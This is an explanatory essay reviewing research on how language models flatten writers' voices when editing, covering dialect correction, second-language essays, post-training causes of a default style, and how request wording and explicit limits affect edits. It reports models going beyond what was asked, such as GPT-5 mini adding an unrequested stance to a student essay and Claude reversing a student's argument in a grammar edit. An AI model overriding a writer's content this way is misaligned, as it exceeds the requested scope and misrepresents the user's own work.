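*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models favour standard English even when the writer is using African American English. The researchers used 17,479 tweets, each paired with a standard English translation. They gave six open-weight models the first half of each tweet and compared how strongly each model favoured the dialect and standard versions of the second half. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Over the whole set, all six leaned towards the standard version, and negative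 concord, as in "ain't doing no dishes", was among the strongest triggers.

In this test, the model continues a text and has to choose the next words itself. When editing, it can copy the writer's own words, so the preference could be weaker, although it could still affect what the model writes wherever it departs from the draft. In addition, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced the standard translations, so part of the preference may be for machine-written wording in general rather than for standard English.

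*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses the dialect. A literature review in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes a study in which African American users felt alienated both by writing tools that failed to recognise their dialect and by tools that tried to imitate it. In another study it describes, speakers of the dialect rated chatbots lower the more dialect features the chatbots used. Adding dialect features to a standard rewrite is therefore unlikely to repair the damage. An editor can instead keep the dialect that writers used themselves, which requires no imitation.

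### Writing in a second language

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, had four models polish 106 argumentative essays about part-time jobs or a smoking ban. The writers were university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan with upper-intermediate English. The essays used words that address or include the reader, such as "we", "you" and "our", 17.2 times per 1,000 words before polishing and between 1.9 and 4.6 times afterwards, depending on the model.

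The clearest loss was in how the students addressed their readers. Other signs of stance didn't all change in the same way. Gemini 1.5 halved the rate of hedges such as "perhaps", from 8.0 to 4.0 per 1,000 words, while GPT-4o left it almost unchanged and DeepSeek V3.2 raised it slightly to 8.7.

The loss of "we" and "you" is well supported, but Liu and Zhu's claim that the essays also became more alike in voice needs better evidence. They cite the standard deviation for these reader-directed words, which fell from 22.9 to between 3.2 and 8.1. But a count that falls close to zero has little room to vary, and relative to the average, the spread grew for three of the four models.

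The prompt also explains much of this. It told the models to polish the essays comprehensively and bring them up to the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", and academic writing in English often avoids "you". Liu and Zhu didn't run the same prompt on essays by native speakers, so their results can't show that second-language writers lose more of their voice than native speakers do.

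*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) compares the effects of GPT-4o's polishing on samples of scientific abstracts by Chinese authors who weren't native English speakers and by native speakers at American and British institutions. The effects were broadly similar for both groups, and far smaller than the differences that already existed between them. Second-language writers didn't clearly lose more in this study, but it measured the complexity of the language, and abstracts are so standardised that neither group had much voice to lose.

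Another way to study the question is to train a program to guess a writer's native language from their English, which should become harder if editing removes traces of that language. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) prints one learner's text in several versions. The learner wrote that learning a language has "four parts". A model correcting the text changed this to "four components", and a model paraphrasing it wrote "four key areas". The program labelled the corrected version as the work of a Hindi speaker and the paraphrase as that of a Chinese speaker. "Four parts" was already correct English, so even the correction changed more than errors. This is a single example and can't show how often that happens.

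Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, applied the same kind of test to academic abstracts by writers from eight native-language groups. Traces of the writers' native languages had been fading for years, and they faded more before language models became common than afterwards, so some of the convergence in academic English has other causes. But when Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts, the program's accuracy fell further than it had between periods, so heavier use of models could speed up the convergence.

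In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without autocomplete suggestions from a model. The suggestions led the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. Autocomplete suggestions appear before the writer has finished a thought, so they can influence what the writer decides to say as well as how they say it, whereas an editor works on sentences that already exist. The experiment supports the idea that a model's defaults suit some writers better than others, but it didn't measure how much of a finished draft a model would change.

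Rewriting can also blur other signs of who wrote a text. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), programs that guess personal traits from writing became less accurate after models had rewritten it, though they still did much better than chance. Their errors tended to make authors seem older, male, politically liberal and less empathetic. By that measure, a young woman's writing would usually move further from her own profile than an older man's would from his. Readers may still form quite different impressions of the author than these programs do.

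### Models released since summer 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. Desai and colleagues tested newer ones, but their aim was to learn whether rewriting could protect anonymous authors. They told Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Then they asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 who had written the text, without giving them a list of candidates or web access.

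| Type of text | Model naming the author | Correct before rewriting | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The rewriting had a larger effect on peer reviews that had never been public, where accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41% to about 15%. But even when a new model was used to hide the author, it often failed. These failures don't show that the author's style survived, because models could still identify the author from content that the rewriting was supposed to preserve, such as the subject of a paper or the earlier work it mentions.

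The authors who remained recognisable were mostly those whose writing the model had probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the author correctly for 32 of these before the rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. It could almost never name writers who have published little, even from their original stories, so this test can't show how much of their style a newer model would remove.

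## Where does the default style come from?

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage can affect which wordings the model tends to produce. The model first learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given, matching the legal language of a contract or the tone of an angry forum post. A base model therefore has no single style, although it gives common phrases a higher probability than rare ones when either would fit.

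*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, often written by other models, and its probabilities shift towards the wording of those answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras describe an open example, the Olmo 3 family, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). One version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two models, and another learned partly from the output of older GPT models. If the example answers share a style, the new model can pick it up along with the content.

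Developers then train the model on ratings. People, or models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. If raters pick the smoother of two equally correct answers slightly more often, the model will learn to write smoothly, even if the rating instructions never mention smoothness.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

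In the standard method, a separate *reward model* learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score, called its reward. Developers then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model's probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move away from their starting values. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The best possible balance between the two has a known form, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use as their starting point:

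new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so you still have to rescale the results to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when you compare two wordings, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "Forty years he had her" and the more polished "He had owned her for forty years". If the polished version gets 0.2 more reward and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(2), or about 7.4, so 50:50 becomes 88:12. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.05) it becomes 98:2, and with a stronger one (β = 0.5) only 60:40. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can end up nearly always choosing a wording that raters like only a little better.

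The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. It also applies to whole answers, so a word becomes more common only if answers containing it tend to score higher. The formula no longer holds if developers drop the penalty, as Olmo 3's developers did in the last stage of training.

### Copying against polishing

When a model edits, this preference competes with its tendency to copy the draft. Suppose the author's next word is 999 times as probable as a more polished alternative before the ratings have any effect. If the ratings then favour the alternative by a factor of 7.4, the author's word is still 135 times as probable. In an essay with 100 such places, the model would replace less than one word on average.

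Now suppose the request is to improve the essay, and copying is only 4 times as probable as polishing. The same factor of 7.4 changes the odds from 4:1 for the author's word to almost 2:1 against it, so the model replaces about 65 of the 100. The same default can therefore change almost nothing in one edit and most of the text in another.

The reward can also depend on the request. If raters mark down needless changes in a proofread text, the factor makes edits that keep the author's wording more likely. Under the formula, training magnifies whatever the raters reward, whether that is a default style or the author's own.

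There is some evidence of this competition in practice. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) needed to repair the spacing in three collections of corrected sentences, most of them by learners of English. They told Llama 3.1 70B to change only spaces, but it changed something else in 6% to 8% of the sentences. In one collection they checked all 284 of these, and 81% contained necessary corrections that the human annotators had missed. Another 3% contained optional changes, and in 13% the model failed to fix a mistake or introduced a new one. So the model usually copied the wording, and when it didn't, it mostly moved the text towards standard English.

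Models can also change much more than errors. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on student essays, models asked for minimal edits still cut the use of pronouns by 31% to 56%. When the students revised their own essays, the use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

### Before and after post-training

If post-training creates the default style, a model should write less like people afterwards than it did before. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) with Llama 3, which Meta released in both base and post-trained versions. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of a range of human texts, such as academic papers, podcast transcripts and film scripts. They gave each model the first chunk and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the author's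 real second chunk on 66 features of grammar and style, using 8,290 texts.

The base models used these features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions and GPT-4o differed much more from human writing. Post-trained models used two to five times as many present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", and 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models also overused some odd words, though the smaller one overused "Deborah" largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

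Base models don't write exactly like people either. A simple type of classifier could tell their texts from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with roughly 93% to 98% for post-trained models. A more flexible type did better than the simple one on the base models.

This is good evidence about cause because the two versions of Llama 3 share the same initial training, so something in post-training must have produced most of the difference between them. Meta hasn't documented the process in enough detail to show whether the example answers or the ratings were responsible. The test also suits base models, which are built to continue a text, and it involved new writing, not editing. Still, the post-trained models moved away from the author's style even when they were given 500 words of it and told to match it.

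*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best overall. But base models weren't consistently better. GPT-3.5 Turbo in its base form did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0, so how a model chooses among probable words can matter as much as its training.

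### Which stage is responsible?

Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 copies the same prompts, drawn from 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to story writing. Each copy answered each prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change from comparing answers | Change in final stage | Variety left |
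|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (two models wrote the examples) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (examples from more sources) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

All figures are shares of the base model's variety. Six other copies skipped the first two stages and trained only on rewards, and they kept 93% of that variety on average.

The answers became more alike in meaning, but not in vocabulary. For stories, the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the Think version, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Van Nuenen's rewritten stories also combined a wider vocabulary with more predictable text. A model acting as judge preferred the post-trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which helps explain why developers accept the loss of variety in meaning.

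Each copy differs from the one before it by a single stage, so researchers can trace the losses to particular stages. It is less clear why the two versions lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the training examples, but Instruct was also trained from a copy of Think, so breadth wasn't the only difference.

Other models lose variety at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and training on comparisons reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a loss isn't inevitable, since some models are more varied than the human data they should match. A loss of variety is only indirect evidence about style, because a model's answers can all make the same point without being especially polished.

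A model's default style needn't be the most common style in its training data. When given little direction, current models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, although the name is rare in both literature and training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces this habit in Olmo 3 to about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the model's post-training data, or less than 4%. If the same is true of phrasing, a modest number of examples could give a model a habit that few human writers share.

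### What raters reward

Ratings could favour a default style if people tend to prefer familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. It measures familiarity, or typicality, as the average probability that a base model gives to an answer's tokens. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated the more helpful of the two rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality between them went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

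The effect was smaller in a broader test with less careful matching. Across four collections of ratings, five base models gave the winning answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the collections.

If raters do reward typicality, the formula from earlier becomes:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(other reward / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

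α is the weight that raters give to typicality. When it is positive, γ is greater than 1, and wordings that were already likely become even more likely. For example, with γ = 2, the ratio between two otherwise equally good wordings goes from 60:40 to 36:16, or about 69:31. The measured values of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, but they can't be put directly into this formula because they come from average probabilities per token, and the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

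Typicality depends on the context, and when the context contains a draft and a request to proofread it, the most typical answer is a near-copy of the draft. A bias toward typical text should therefore make a model more likely to do what it was already likely to do, whether that is copying or rewriting. If copying starts at 90:10, for example, γ = 2 takes it to about 99:1. On its own, the bias doesn't explain why a model would replace an author's words during a proofread. It could do so if raters judged the finished text without comparing it to the draft, because they would then reward wording that is typical in general.

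Ratings correlate with typicality, but this may be because typical answers are also clearer or better organised, even when answers are matched on correctness. The claim that biased ratings make a model less varied rests on a mathematical derivation. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings with the bias removed.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate" by imitating the rating process with human participants. The participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. This supports the idea that word choice affects ratings, but it doesn't show how much the ratings then change a model.

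Juzek and Ward also point out that raters and users may expect different things of a text. Outsiders can't easily check how much the two groups differ, because there is little public information about who the raters are, according to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). A model could replace a writer's voice with a style that suits raters who have never read anything else by that writer and have no reason to value the quirks of that voice.

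### Can further training change the default?

Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to make fewer changes. They trained it on two collections of learners' sentences and their corrections, and varied how many of the sentences contained errors. To create extra sentences that needed no change, they used each corrected sentence as both the draft and the right answer. For example, the model should change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", but leave "Alice has a cat" as it is.

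| Training sentences | Share with errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Original mixture | 65–69% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Extra correct sentences added | 40–41% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The instruction was the same every time and asked for "only minimal changes where necessary", so the difference must have come from the training data. Training on more sentences that needed no change made the model edit less, though it also missed more errors.

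In a separate experiment, the last part of training used sentences with errors, then only correct ones, which the model had to copy. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. With a low rate for the correct sentences, precision was 0.66 and recall was 0.58. With a rate five times as high, precision rose to 0.80 but recall fell to 0.25, so the model left about three-quarters of the errors in place. A setting in between gave the best F0.5 score.

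Preference training can produce a polished default style, but it can also produce a cautious editor, as the results for a model by Liang and colleagues (2025) show. They used edit-wise preference optimisation, which applies preference training to individual edits. Staruch and colleagues compare their own work with Liang's model, which had a slightly higher F0.5 on one standard test (0.703 against 0.692) and a lower one on another (0.759 against 0.774). The two teams started from different models, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

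These experiments didn't measure voice, only corrections, but the extra training sentences are relevant to both. Many of them were correct without being fluent, and the model learned to leave them unchanged. This should keep it from needlessly polishing a plain or slightly awkward sentence, but it probably wouldn't protect dialect such as "Me and my brother".

Post-training also doesn't erase everything the base model could do. *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for several answers with a probability for each, which increased the variety of their creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model answers can't restore lost variety, but they tested switching off its written reasoning, not asking for several alternatives. The default seems to be a strong tendency that developers can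 retrain and users can partly work around.

### Learning one person's style

A more ambitious approach would be to give a model a default style that matches the person it edits for. Training on human writing can change a model's style. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on people's replies in 739 conversations about giving to charity. Larger models that were only instructed to play the same people wrote more complex replies than either the people or the fine-tuned model. But the training replies came from many people, so the fine-tuned model learned the usual style of such conversations rather than any one person's.

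Imitating an individual is harder. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular authors. When the researchers plotted the reviews by similarity, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster, so the models kept recognisable styles of their own. Reviews by GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were further from the human reviews on the plot than those by the other two models. These distances are only a rough guide, because this type of plot (t-SNE) shows which texts are close neighbours more reliably than how far apart the clusters are.

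Editing should be easier for a model than imitation, because the model can copy most of the draft. To test whether training on a writer's past work helps, researchers could fine-tune a model on that work, have it edit new drafts by the same writer, and compare the results with the original model's edits. They would also need a copy trained on another writer's work, to tell whether the first model had learned its writer's habits or had only learned to polish less.

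## What happens when the request leaves the extent of the editing open?

A writer who pastes in a draft and types "make this better" hasn't said which passages the model may change, how much it may change them, or what counts as better. The model could settle each of these in several ways, even for a single sentence like this one from the boat paragraph: "She leaked, she stank of deisel, and I have never been so fond of a thing that tried so regular to drown me."

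| Left open | What the writer might want | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Work on the ending only | She leaked, she stank of deisel, and I have never been so fond of a thing that tried so hard to drown me. |
| Depth | Correct the spelling | She leaked, she stank of diesel, and I have never been so fond of a thing that tried so regular to drown me. |
| Depth | Smooth the wording too | She leaked and stank of diesel, yet I have never been so fond of anything that tried so regularly to drown me. |
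| Standard | Shorter | She leaked, she stank, and I loved her. |
| Standard | More formal | Although the vessel leaked and smelled strongly of diesel, I remained deeply attached to it. |
| Standard | More vivid | She leaked at every seam, she reeked of diesel, and I never loved anything that tried so hard to drown me. |

All six versions are fair responses to "make this better". The short one keeps the narrator's bluntness but loses the joke, and the formal one loses both.

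A more specific verb often settles only one of three things: the goal of the edit, the passage it covers, or how much the text may change. "Shorten this" gives a goal, but a model could meet it by cutting one sentence or by rewording all of them. "Fix the ending" identifies the passage but doesn't limit how much of it may change. "Rewrite" allows any amount of change without giving a goal. "Proofread" comes closest to settling all three, at least for people who use the word as professional editors do.

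The model's training will largely determine whatever the writer leaves open. If an open request also makes the model less likely to copy the original wording, it should change the same text much more after an open request than after a narrow one.

### Five requests for the same essays

The student-essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues comes close to testing what happens when a request leaves the extent of the editing open. Using five different requests, they gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku the first drafts of 86 student essays and an expert's comments on them. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the comments ranged from reasoning and evidence to word choice.

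| Name in the paper | What the prompt told the model to do |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

The request "Revise the essay" doesn't specify which passages to change, how heavily to edit them or what standard to meet, and the models changed a great deal in response. The table shows how much the frequency of each kind of word rose or fell compared with the first draft. In the students' own revisions, these frequencies typically changed by less than 5%.

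| Kind of word | Change in the models' general revisions |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, such as "I" and "they" | −40% to −60% |
| Determiners, such as "the" and "some" | −25% to −50% |
| Adjectives | +57% to +90% |
| Coordinating conjunctions, such as "and" | +13% to +90% |

The general revisions also contained 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. Claude changed the vocabulary least of the three models, but its average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.476 was still well above the students' own 0.2 to 0.3.

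One student's essay opened with four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. When prompted to "Revise the essay", GPT-5 mini kept all four benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. It also added that continued investment and deployment are "the responsible course", which the student hadn't said. The prompt didn't rule out any of these changes. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate heavy rewriting, so it may not be typical.

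The completion and expansion requests produced the largest changes in meaning. Both called for new material, so these changes are weak evidence of over-editing.

### A "minimal" edit that wasn't

The results for the "minimal" request look more worrying. Adjectives rose by 40% to 87%, and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%, almost as much as in the general revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this request as asking only for necessary corrections, and conclude that the changes persist even when people ask for minimal edits. Van Nuenen cites the experiment in much the same way.

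But the prompt printed in the appendix told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. It restricted only the word count, so a model could replace every sentence and still follow it. It is therefore misleading to say that these models were asked for minimal edits, and the fall in pronouns isn't evidence that models ignore such a request.

The vocabulary scores support this reading. When the models also had the expert's comments, divergence under the "minimal" request averaged about 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the model. Claude's general revisions scored 0.476, so Claude replaced more of the students' vocabulary under the "minimal" request than under the general one. That makes sense if "rewrite" permits more change than "revise".

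### What the expert's comments did

Of the five requests, only the one for grammar was narrow. Its main results are hard to interpret because the models also had the expert's comments. A comment such as "give more evidence for this claim" calls for new content, which a grammar edit shouldn't add. None of the five printed prompts mentions the comments or sets a priority between the request and the comments.

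Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the requests without the comments. They used sentence embeddings to measure how much each essay's meaning changed between drafts, with larger numbers meaning a bigger change.

| Grammar request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Without the expert's comments | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| With the expert's comments | 0.033 | 0.042 |

Adding the comments roughly tripled the shift. The charts of word types are consistent with this, since the scale for grammar edits extends to about −10% without the comments and to −40% with them.

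Much of the change that Abdulhai and colleagues found in grammar edits therefore probably came from the comments. A person who pastes in a teacher's comments and asks for a grammar check is in effect making two requests, and the model may act on both. In the grammar edit where Claude reversed a student's reasoning about whether America was ready for self-driving cars, it also added that the tension caused by these cars would last "until production costs are reduced". The comments could explain this addition. The student's passage doesn't mention production costs, and no grammar rule requires them, but an expert might well have asked for more detail. The comments are less likely to explain the reversed argument, which looks like a plain mistake.

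With open requests, the comments seem to have had the opposite effect on at least one measure, since the models changed emotional language even more without them. Comments can narrow an open request by identifying particular problems, but they can also add tasks to a narrow one. They didn't consistently reduce the change in meaning, though. With the "rewrite" prompt, they reduced Gemini's shift from about 0.35 to 0.31 but increased GPT-5 mini's from 0.24 to 0.29. These figures come from a different embedding, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

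The fairest test of scope in this experiment compares the requests made without the comments. On that second embedding, the grammar request moved the essays by about 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, while the "rewrite" prompt moved the same essays by 0.35 and 0.24. The broader request's shift was about nine times as large for Gemini and five times as large for GPT-5 mini. This is good evidence that the wording of a request strongly affects how much a model changes a text.

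This evidence about voice is less direct, because the embeddings mainly capture meaning. Still, the chart of word types suggests that grammar edits without comments also changed style much less. No copyeditor edited the essays for comparison, so we can't tell whether the remaining changes were more than the grammar required. All the essays were student arguments on one topic, edited by the companies' smaller, cheaper models of the time.

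### "Improve" against "rewrite"

Words such as "improve" and "better" may lead the model to apply its own standard. If so, a request without such words should produce smaller changes. Van Nuenen tested this on the 300 personal stories by changing the request from one to improve each story while preserving its meaning to "Please rewrite the following story." The figures below are the average size of the change across the 13 markers of style, in Cohen's d.

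| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 |

Without the evaluative word, all 13 markers still moved in the same direction as before, and only Claude made smaller changes. Van Nuenen presents these averages as descriptive and didn't test whether the 5% difference between them could be due to chance. The difference may not mean much, since research van Nuenen cites has found that a model's output can vary even between prompts with the same meaning.

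The "rewrite" prompt also leaves out the instruction to preserve the meaning. This could have led to bigger changes and hidden a benefit from removing "improve", and the experiment can't separate the two effects. But it does show that a model can push a story towards its default style even when the prompt doesn't include the word "improve".

The placement of the instruction made only a modest difference. In a test on 100 stories, Van Nuenen put it in the user's message and in the system message, where developers usually place standing instructions. The two patterns of change were similar (median correlation 0.82).

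None of this tests whether a narrower request protects a writer's voice, because both prompts allow broad changes. "Improve" leaves the depth of editing open, and "rewrite" invites extensive changes. A proper test would give a model the same stories with separate requests to proofread, copyedit and improve them, then compare the 13 markers. Van Nuenen measured style using only broad requests, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues varied the scope but focused on meaning. The two experiments suggest that narrowing the task matters more than avoiding words of praise or criticism.

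### How developers want models to read vague requests

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, which includes interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of its examples, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal a reading.

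That example protects the essay's content more clearly than its voice. Improving the flow of the boat paragraph could mean joining its short sentences, adding transitions and replacing "Forty years he had her" with something smoother. These edits would keep the content but remove much of what makes the narrator recognisable.

Other parts of the constitution come closer to protecting voice. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect standards that people hold without stating them, such as a programmer's wish to stay in the same programming language. A writer's wish to keep sounding like herself could easily be one of these. They also say that when Claude fixes one bug in a program, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. A copyeditor follows much the same rule when she queries an odd phrase instead of replacing it.

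The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on the consequences of a wrong assumption, which models should balance against the inconvenience of a question. The model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear. For example, a model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume the city in New York and mention the assumption. But if someone wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should first ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card would be of little use.

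When asked to improve a personal essay, the model has enough to make a reasonable start, as with Rochester. But the result also depends on things that only the writer knows, as with the card, although her draft already shows a good deal about how she writes.

Another of OpenAI's rules could work against an unusual voice. When instructions are ambiguous, models should generally assume that users have goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". This is sensible for most requests and avoids trivial questions. But if the average person who types "make this better" wants smooth, standard prose, a writer who likes her sentence fragments will get it too. To avoid this, the model would need to treat the fragments as a sign of what she wants rather than as faults. OpenAI does tell its models to consider context and likely implicit preferences, which allows for this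 but leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

The rules are stricter when a model takes actions. It should stay within the agreed scope and seek approval before going beyond it. If a user asks a model to clean up an inbox, for example, OpenAI wants it to show what it plans to remove before removing anything. An edit made directly in the only copy of a manuscript arguably deserves the same care, since the old wording could be hard to recover. In an ordinary chat, the original draft remains further up the page.

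These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also presents its rules as intended behavior.

### When is it worth asking?

OpenAI's trade-off can be written as a simple rule. If *p* is the chance that the model's guess is wrong, a question is worth asking when

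*p* × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose a writer needs 20 seconds to answer a question about how much to edit, and five minutes to find and undo an unwanted rewrite of a one-page letter. Asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 20/300, or about 7%. For a two-line message that takes 30 seconds to fix, the chance would have to be above 67%. These times are invented, but they show why a fixed rule, such as always asking, would serve people badly.

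The calculation also assumes that the writer notices the problem, but Baumler and colleagues' participants mostly seemed not to notice the model's style that remained in their drafts. A writer who doesn't notice the change loses no time, so under the rule the guess does no harm, but the letter still sounds less like her. Whether that matters depends on whether she or the recipient would mind.

Editing too much is also harder for the writer to fix than editing too little. If the model only corrects the spelling, a writer who wanted more can see that at once and ask again. But if she wanted only a spelling check and the model rewrites everything, she has to compare the two versions to find out what she has lost, or start over. This is a strong argument for making the lighter edit when a request is unclear. The lighter edit also fits OpenAI's advice that a model can take "safe, conservative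 actions" when it's unclear what the user wants.

But a light edit can also do too little. Someone writing a job application in a second language may type "make this better" because she wants idiomatic English, and correcting two commas would help her little. She may not know that asking again would get her more. Askell and colleagues argue that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and that excessive caution also has real downsides.

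A model can avoid much of this dilemma by editing and asking in the same reply, which OpenAI recommends where possible. For the boat paragraph, a model could correct "deisel" and "isnt", then ask whether the writer also wants it to standardise "Me and my brother" and "so regular". She would get a useful edit straight away and could settle the rest with a one-word answer. The model could also return a light edit and a heavier one side by side, so that she could choose the one that sounds right without having to describe what she wants. That works well for a paragraph but is tedious for a 20-page report.

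The models in van Nuenen's experiment evidently didn't often reply with a question instead of an edit, since there were 2,700 requests and the analysis covers 2,700 rewrites. This is only weak evidence of what models do in practice, because van Nuenen wasn't studying whether models ask questions, and the requests came through a programming interface, with nobody waiting to answer. A model in a chat app might behave differently, particularly if its developer has given it instructions about when to ask.

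"Should I correct mistakes only, or reword sentences too?" is a better first question than "What tone would you like?", because the answer determines how much of the writer's own wording the model should leave in place. The question about tone concerns only the standard for the edit, and it assumes that the writer wants a new tone. If she answers "friendly", her answer still doesn't establish whether the model may change every sentence.

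## How well do explicit limits keep a model from rewriting?

A writer can put a limit on edits in the request. The limit might be a goal, such as "keep my voice", a rule about the size of each change, such as "make the smallest edit that fixes the error", or a list of permitted changes. The model has to work out which edits would break a goal, whereas anyone can check an edit against a list. Researchers have tested all three kinds of limit, but the tests of goals looked at style and opinion, while the tests of rules and lists counted corrections.

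### Asking the model to preserve the voice

Van Nuenen's experiment on 300 personal stories included the prompt "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone." The standard prompt differed only in asking the model to improve the story "while preserving its meaning". The table gives the average size of the change across the 13 markers of style, in Cohen's d.

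| Model | Preserve the meaning | Preserve the voice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |
| Average | 1.11 | 0.76 | 32% |

Asking models to keep the author's voice reduced their changes to the stories by about a third. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without this instruction than Claude or Gemini did with it.

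The instruction reduced the rise in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Vocabulary diversity still rose by 35%, compared with 53% under the standard prompt. Van Nuenen explains these uneven results by saying that a prompt can restrain what a model adds more easily than what it removes.

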